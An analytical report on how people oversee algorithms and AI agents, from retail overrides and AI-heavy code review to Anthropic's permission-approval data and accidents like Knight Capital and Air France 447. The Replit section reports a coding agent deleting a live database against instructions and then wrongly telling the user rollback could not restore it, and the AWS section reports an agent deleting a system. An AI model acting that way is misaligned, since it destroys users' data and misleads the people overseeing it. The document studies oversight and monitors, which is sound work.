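*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a randomised experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. Software identified products to remove from particular stores, and merchants could keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchant's decision in the others. The main analysis covered about 4,400 products and more than 540,000 combinations of product and store.

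Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products. Each product appeared in both groups of stores, so the result can't be due merely to merchants intervening on unusual products.

A merchant's private information could plausibly help with growing products. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, which describes research at a car-parts retailer, notes that predictive models tend to react slowly to changing conditions and miss information that nobody has digitised. A merchant may know that a new part will soon sell well even though its sales history is short. For a mature product, the software already has years of sales data, and the merchant may just be reluctant to drop a familiar item.

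A second experiment had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used. This raised profits by 4.92% compared with automation alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants.

In a web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues show how to separate useful information from noise. Let e be the error in the algorithm's forecast and h the change that a merchant makes. The variance of the error after the change is

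Var(e) + Var(h) + 2Cov(e, h)

Changes unrelated to the algorithm's errors have zero covariance with them, so they only add noise. Merchants reduce the variance only if they lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low often enough to make Cov(e, h) less than −½Var(h). A merchant with real information can therefore make forecasts worse by reacting to too many things that don't matter.

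In the experiment, Var(h) was about 2,361 and Cov(e, h) was about −2,065. The merchants' changes therefore added about 2,361 to the variance but removed about 4,130 (twice the covariance), a net reduction of about 1,769. Their private information outweighed the noise they added.

The tenth of products with the highest total margins produced 66% of the extra profit from adjustments, and the top fifth produced 97%. Adjustments lowered profits in three of the four lowest-margin tenths, though the evidence is weak for one of them. According to the appendix's figures, adjusting only the top 30% of products would have produced a gain about 7% larger than adjusting all of them. The researchers calculated this after seeing the results, so a company should test the rule on new products before adopting it.

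Among established products, merchants changed 82% of the high-margin forecasts and 79% of the low-margin ones, so they were not focusing on the products where a better forecast is worth most. A company could free much of their time by sending them only those products.

In the first experiment, merchants replaced the software's final decision, while in the second they supplied information and let the algorithm work out the stock levels. The second arrangement may be better because it keeps people away from calculations that software does well. But the two experiments also involved different decisions and products, and neither randomly assigned merchants to change an input or an output.

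*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tested another way to use planners' information. The algorithm learned how much weight to give human judgement and repeatedly adjusted that weight. In a laboratory experiment combined with a field study, this method produced more accurate forecasts than letting planners adjust the final forecast or feeding their judgement into the model as an ordinary input. It needs a record of planners' past judgements, so it may be least useful for new kinds of events.

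The best arrangement may also depend on the forecast. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, used a retail field experiment to compare different amounts of human involvement. They proposed that accuracy depends largely on how uncertain the prediction is and how far ahead it extends.

### Workers who change packing instructions

Private information is only one reason to depart from an algorithm. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where workers receive software instructions on which box to use and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages.

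Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of deviations from packing instructions. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something that leads to a better solution, for example that a soft item will squash into a smaller box. In a "complexity deviation", the worker can't or won't follow the instructions exactly. For example, the items may fit the recommended box only in a difficult arrangement, so the worker takes a larger one.

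Imdahl reports in slides on the study that about three-quarters of the changes were to larger boxes and that packing took 50% longer when workers changed the box. Changing the box may not have caused the whole delay, because awkward packages take longer anyway and workers are more likely to change the box for them.

The researchers therefore trained software to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance, rather than testing a ban on workers' changes. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

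If each change of box added 50% to packing time, the fall in changes would explain a saving of only about 2.5%. The new instructions may also have been easier to follow for workers who would not have changed the box. Either way, the experiment measures the benefit of better instructions, not the harm from letting workers depart from them. Any extra cardboard or delivery space would reduce the saving.

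### Filtering overrides

Software might be able to tell helpful overrides from harmful ones. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two field experiments with about 700,000 products at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. Some overrides improved commercial results and others worsened them. The researchers could predict which were likely to help, so the company could block the rest.

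This compromise is attractive for routine pricing, but a filter learns mostly from ordinary cases. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes an automated pricing error that listed thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A manager correcting such an error needs to make a far larger change than usual, and a filter that treats extreme changes as mistakes might block it. A company would therefore need a separate way to stop sales in an emergency.

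Companies can also respond to overrides by forbidding them. In 2026, Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* reported that managers were bypassing software that decides where staff should work. Some said it recommended staffing cuts after brief drops in package volume, or moved workers away from urgent areas. An Amazon planning document described enforcement as its most effective tool. The managers' complaints show what information the software may lack, but not whether their staffing decisions were better. Amazon could find out by letting managers at a random sample of warehouses override the software for several weeks, then comparing delays and labour costs with those at the other sites.

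## Workplace data and incident reports from software engineering

Software companies keep better records of their decisions than most warehouses do. Their systems log who wrote each change to a program, who approved it, when customers received it and whether anyone later undid it. AI agents, which use software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, now do much of this work. The records show how rapid growth in machine output affects human approval.

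### One change, from writing to rollback

Suppose a developer wants an online shop's payment service to respond faster and asks an agent to keep recent payment records in memory. The agent edits the files and runs tests, sometimes asking permission before each command. The agent or the developer then opens a pull request, which proposes adding the change to the team's shared code. Reviewers can comment or ask for corrections before somebody merges the change. The team packages merged changes into a release and deploys it to the servers that customers use, often starting with a few. Monitoring software then tracks errors and delays.

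Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in IT operations, describe how a software release can fail. The new version of a payment service never deletes stored records, so its memory fills up and payments slow down. The checkout retries the slow payments, and the extra traffic slows them further. Restarting the service clears the memory and seems to fix the problem for a while. Only a rollback to the previous release removes the cause, and customers may still have to wait for the backlog of payments to clear.

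| Step | What agents can do | Where a person may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Edit files, run commands and tests | Approving a plan or each command |
| Review | Comment on pull requests and, at some companies, approve them | Before the merge |
| Deployment | Run deployment commands if they have permission | Before the release reaches customers |
| Monitoring | Search records and suggest a cause | Accepting the diagnosis |
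| Rollback | Carry out recovery actions within set limits | Approving the action or setting the limits |

### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people who see many such requests stop paying close attention to them. The company has since published data on what users do, some of it to justify changing the product.

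Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

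Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users who approve each command can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. More interruptions therefore don't prove closer attention. Many also had little to do with preventing harm. In Claude's classification, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow or doing too much in 17%.

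Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August users were approving 97% of permission requests. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so that figure alone is not evidence of carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, but they suggest that people exercise judgement when they consider a whole approach instead of one more command.

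Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to an automated classifier, a program that blocks actions it judges harmful. The published totals imply these counts:

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it |
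|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. People caught 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so their errors overlapped.

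People also got worse at blocking dangerous commands as a session went on, stopping about 17% of them early and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Each tester in the experiment saw one dangerous command, and Anthropic reported no matching error rate for safe commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had little at stake, like the students in the experiments on automated aids.

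Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own settings and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each.

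The programmer Simon Willison agreed that the classifier was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, but its experiment suggests that such a review will work poorly if the reviewer has already handled fifty requests that afternoon.

### What engineers learn when AI helps them

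A person who approves code also needs to understand it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes an experiment in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant for the coding tasks, then tested everyone without it. The assisted group averaged 50% on the test, compared with 67% for the others. The assisted group finished the coding tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

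The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs when an agent's code is wrong. Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better than those who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference may only reflect that more curious engineers asked more questions.

The test came right after one short session, and the AI was a chat assistant, not an agent that works alone, so the result can't show how much engineers would know after a year. It still gives some support to Bainbridge's worry that later generations of operators would never acquire the skills their predecessors brought from manual work.

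### Review when output doubles

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

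AI probably did not cause the whole increase. The researchers compared developers who had started using AI with colleagues in the same months and estimated a gain of about 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of use. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company also had many new projects and no limit on AI spending, so conditions were unusually favourable for such a target.

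Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying these percentages to every 100 pull requests in the earlier period gives a rough picture of the change:

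| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, so their workload had not fallen, but about nine times as many changes as before went through without human review. As the queueing calculation would predict, the company could not have kept its old standard of review without many more reviewers or much longer waits.

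Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also reported more and larger pull requests, fatigue, and reviews that colleagues rushed or skipped. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

Open-source projects have changed less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for most of it. Among "fleet operators", a group with much stronger signs of automation, the review rate was below 30%.

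### What merge and revert rates miss

He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality in the measures the company had. AI-written pull requests were as likely to be merged as others by the same author in the same month. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

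A merge shows only that a change passed the company's checks, not whether those checks became weaker. If reviewers start approving without reading, the merge rate stays the same or rises. At this company the rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as a small change, but the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

Reversals come later and are more informative, but somebody has to notice the fault, connect it to a particular change and choose to undo that change rather than fix it. The payment service with the growing memory use might run for weeks before anyone did this, and a security flaw can stay unnoticed for years. Reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, so reversals fell as a share of pull requests.

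Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or bugs in the new AI-written code, because they had no data from the company's issue tracker.

None of these measures covers what reviewers learn from reading each other's code. If a reviewer approves the payment change without studying it, the company may not notice a problem until the service runs out of memory while the author is on holiday, and the reviewer doesn't know the code well enough to fix it.

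The company could test its reviewers better by planting known faults in a sample of pull requests, counting how many the reviewers find, and removing the faults before release. It could run the test separately for human and automated review, and include correct changes to measure how often each objects wrongly.

### When AI reviews AI

Automated review adds most when it catches faults that the author tends to make. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that an AI writer and an AI reviewer may share blind spots if they come from the same model or learned from the same code. His formula for the share of changes in which a fault gets past both is

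average fault rate × average miss rate + covariance of the two

Suppose half of all changes are easy and half are hard. The AI writer puts a fault in 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, and the AI reviewer misses 5% of faults in easy changes and 35% in hard ones. The writer's average rate is 10% and the reviewer's is 20%, so if their errors were independent, 2% of changes would still have a fault after review. The actual figure is 3.2%, because the reviewer is weakest on the hard changes, where the writer makes most of its mistakes.

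Human teams also make the same mistakes as one another. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that a person who reads the AI's verdict first is no longer an independent check. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI systems fail together across writing, defending and testing software, but nobody has measured all three at once.

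Teams can reduce the overlap without adding people. A program that measures memory use under heavy traffic would detect the payment fault whichever model wrote the code. It would not detect that the developer had asked for the wrong feature, which is why Ghanem leaves a person in charge of the specification.

### From written code to released software

Extra code can pile up at several steps, including review. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

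Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. For all AI tools together, commits (saved sets of related changes) rose by 180% and releases by 30%. These last two figures are not quite comparable, because the commit figure includes agents that work unattended. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for those agents because they cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

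Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human work that AI has not speeded up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. With equal weights on code and human work, a simplified one-step version of their model is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because human work would stay the same.

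This explanation fits what happened to reviewers at He's company, but the figures do not prove it. More lines can mean wordier code, and a team may put more changes into each release without releasing more often. The researchers also examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either the additional apps were poor or customers had not found them, and the data could not show which.

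### Authority and evidence in IT operations

Mistakes in running software reach customers immediately. Zhao and colleagues define five levels of authority for AI that helps operate such software and apply them to 22 published systems that use language models. They classify each system by what it did when researchers tested it rather than what its designers intended.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Systems |
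|---|---|---|---|
| L0: offline analytic | Scores or ranks the data it receives | Interpret the result and act | 0 |
| L1: copilot | Finds information and recommends | Choose the evidence and carry out the action | 14 |
| L2: read-only investigator | Decides which records to examine | Approve conclusions and make all changes | 6 |
| L3: supervised operator | Prepares or carries out an approved action | Authorise that action | 0 |
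| L4: bounded closed loop | Investigates and takes approved kinds of reversible action | Set the limits and review exceptions | 2 |

Moving from L1 to L2 gives the machine control over what evidence people see. An L2 agent investigating slow payments might examine network delays and never check memory use. The engineer still has full authority over the response, but could approve a rollback of the wrong service.

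For 12 of the 22 systems, the evidence included live use of some component or a study with users. Most of this evidence concerned advice or investigation, and Zhao and colleagues say it shows that people use a system but doesn't show that outcomes improve. No system had a controlled comparison in live operation that measured both recovery and harmful side effects. The only such evidence in the wider literature they reviewed came from Narya, an older system without a language model that took a narrow set of preventive actions on cloud computers. Its developers measured the results over fifteen months.

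The evidence for the two L4 systems, Nissist and STRATUS, is thinner. Nissist carries out the recovery actions its software supports and passes the rest to engineers. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS can undo its own changes, but its developers tested it only in simulated environments. Its safety guarantee holds only if nothing else changes the system at the same time and every action can be fully undone. In practice, several teams may be changing a cloud service at once, and an email to customers cannot be undone.

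No published system was tested at L3, where a person approves individual actions, although many companies would probably consider this arrangement cautious. The survey also leaves out general coding agents, so it does not show how much authority companies give them in practice. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that agents had acted outside their authorised scope.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Accident reports show in more detail whether a person could have intervened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight Capital, a share-trading firm, describes an accident that involved no AI. Knight's software split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012 Knight's engineers added code for a new trading programme and reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003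 but never deleted.

A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened on 1 August, the new setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. An earlier change had disconnected the part of the program that recognised when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

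People had time to prevent the loss but very little time to limit it once it began. Starting about 90 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

Once trading began, the engineers had the authority to act but did not know the cause of the failure. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This rollback, normally a safe response, made the failure worse by activating Power Peg on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. Its position limit was also not linked to an automatic trading stop, which would have worked without a correct diagnosis.

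### Replit, 2025

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It then deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

Lemkin had authority over the project, but he had expressed it only as an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. He learned of the deletion afterwards, so he could not intervene. The agent also told him, incorrectly, that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried it anyway and it worked.

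Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was separating test databases from live ones and adding a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Separation is the stronger remedy because it still works when an agent ignores an instruction. These accounts come from the customer and the company, and no independent investigator has published the full record. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is generated text and not evidence of the cause.

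### Amazon, 2025 and 2026

Amazon and the press disagree about the role of AI in an interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed the use of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the claim that engineers had let AI tools make changes without oversight in at least two outages. The tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator and could act without review. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, one of whom called the outages small but foreseeable.

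Amazon attributed the December interruption to user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also said that the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it.

In both accounts, somebody or something had permission to do more than it should have, which is the point that matters most for the division of work. Whether to call that an AI failure depends on the definition, much as it did with the stuck valve in the nuclear simulator. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same damage. But encouraging staff to use agents increases the number of actions taken under those permissions, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused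 by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a target of 80% weekly use.

According to the newspaper, the engineers had the authority to supervise the agent but chose not to. Amazon has not published its internal report, so it is unclear whether the engineers had enough time or information to stop the agent.

Amazon required peer review for such access afterwards, according to The Decoder. In March 2026, after problems with Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that the company also required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed that coverage too, saying that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

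A senior engineer who knows the payment service might well ask what happens when its memory fills up. The rule gives that engineer authority to stop the change but no extra time to study it. At He's company, most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. Requiring sign-off on code would also do little to stop an agent from acting directly on a live system, as Kiro reportedly did in December. Removing the agent's permission to delete that system would have prevented the interruption, even if nobody had been watching.

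## Accidents in which people had to step in quickly

Knight Capital's engineers had about 45 minutes to stop their software, while the driver of a test car or the crew of a missile battery may have a minute or less. Investigators have reconstructed several such events in enough detail to show what people could see, how long they had, and whether any action available to them would have worked.

### A test car in Tempe

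On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was doing all the driving. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and the software, keep her hands and foot close to the controls, note unusual events on a tablet and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last six seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

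| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
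| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for that situation.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to deal with real hazards. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash once the delay ended, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact.

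The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results with a real car and a dummy on a test track.

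Vasquez could have prevented the crash too. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. But Vasquez had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, and according to records, her phone was streaming a television programme.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. That explanation is incomplete, because she put the phone in place before the drive began, so her attention did not simply fade on the road. But she had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and may have learned that she seldom had to intervene.

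Uber had made a lapse more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Supervisors had video of the operators but rarely watched it. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that trigger an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds.

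### Air France 447

Vasquez had only to notice a hazard and brake. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to take over an aircraft and work out what was wrong with it. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night, with 228 people on board and the autopilot flying. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers stopped applying the protections that normally keep pilots from stalling the aircraft. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.)

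The French investigation agency gives this sequence in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012):

- **2:10:05.** The autopilot disconnects. The less experienced of the two co-pilots takes the controls and pulls the nose up. The captain is resting outside the cockpit.
- **2:10:16.** The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds.
- **2:10:36.** The left-hand display shows the correct speed again.
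- **2:10:51.** A continuous stall warning begins. The pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up.
- **2:11:42.** The captain returns, and within seconds the stall warning stops.
- **2:14:28.** The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board.

An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. Messages on the cockpit screen listed the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but none identified the airspeed readings as the cause. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots worry about flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared several times. When the stall warning began, the bars were directing the pilot to climb.

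The stall warning then became misleading. By design, the computers rejected the angle readings that drive the warning whenever measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

At the start, the pilots needed to do very little. Even without its protections, the A330 would have stayed practically level if the pilots had made no nose-up or nose-down input, and it needed only moderate corrections to stop it rolling. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or using the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

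Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely. The BEA found that these crews had not applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either, and had often doubted their stall warnings. Omitting the manoeuvre therefore cannot explain the crash by itself. This flight differed from the others in its climb during the first minute, which used up the aircraft's speed.

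### Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots had to counteract MCAS, an automatic function that was working as programmed but on false data. MCAS tilted the aircraft's tail surface to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). A repair shop had miscalibrated one of the plane's sensors while refurbishing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

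The captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft left the ground, falsely warning of a stall. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain used a switch on his control column to bring it back up, and five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS pushed it down again. He countered MCAS more than 20 times. About a minute before the crash, he handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived.

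Two other switches would have cut power to the motor that MCAS was driving. Using them was the standard response when the motor ran continuously without a command, but this time it kept stopping and starting while the pilots were also getting warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and an alert meant to show when the two sensors' readings differed was not working.

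The previous evening, another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and after several minutes the crew used the switches and flew on to Jakarta. They mentioned neither the switches nor the shaking control column in the maintenance log, so the next crew took off without knowing what had worked.

Indonesia's investigators made 89 findings. Bellamy (2019) reports that they blamed a combination of the sensor, poor reporting and pilot training, the design of MCAS, and weak oversight of its certification. They also found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction were wrong, although they followed industry guidelines. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the movement and correct it within seconds.

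By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines to use the switches. The Ethiopian pilots did so within about 40 seconds of MCAS first acting. This also disabled the electric control they needed to bring the nose back up, leaving only a hand-turned wheel. The aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the wheel too hard for them to turn. The power to the motor came back on, apparently so that they could use the electric control, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

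The pilots had left the engines at take-off power, which raised the aircraft's speed and therefore the force needed to turn the trim wheel. The NTSB objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little weight to the crew's performance. But a procedure that works only below a certain speed is a poor remedy for a fault that pushes the nose down, because an aircraft speeds up as it descends.

Since Boeing's redesign of MCAS, pilots can recover without first identifying the cause. According to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, the system now acts only if both sensors agree, activates once instead of repeatedly, and never moves the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column.

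### Patriot batteries in Iraq

A Patriot battery detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches missiles to intercept them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crews' main contribution was to reject a wrong classification before the battery fired.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, which would have threatened the battery itself. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's automatic identification system but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

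The crew could see a symbol for an incoming missile but had little other information to check it against. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they lacked the wider view of air traffic that headquarters had. The software's criteria were much too broad for the threat from Iraq because they covered anti-radar missiles from all over the world. The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little training in recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

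On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after a false ballistic-missile track appeared on the operators' screens. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not intend to fire yet. The officer didn't know that this order would lead to firing. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

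The US Defense Science Board's review of the Patriot's performance (2005) gives a reason to expect such errors. Allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. A crew told to trust the system would not have known that so many of its targets were false.

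### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity in a collapse that people had even less chance of stopping. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, controlled voltage partly by paying power stations to help regulate it and partly through control-room staff. The staff could switch on shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, but only by hand. Generators had protective devices that disconnected them automatically if the voltage rose too high.

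Two periods of unusual swings in power and voltage began at 12:03 and 12:19. Staff calmed them by reducing exports to France and reconnecting power lines. These recognised remedies also tended to raise the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push it up. Staff asked for another power station in the south to start, which would have taken more than an hour.

The European grid operators' association, ENTSO-E, describes the final sequence in its factual report (2025). Voltage began to climb at about 12:32:00. At 12:32:57, a fault at a substation near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. More solar and wind plants disconnected from 12:33:16, bringing the total generation lost above 2,000 megawatts. Many had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. The lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21, and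 by 12:33:24 the system had collapsed.

The collapse came 84 seconds after the voltage began to climb and 27 seconds after the first large loss. An operator might have seen the voltage rising in the first minute and switched on a reactor or two, but in the last eight seconds nobody could have read the display, decided which reactors to use and switched them on in time to stop the collapse.

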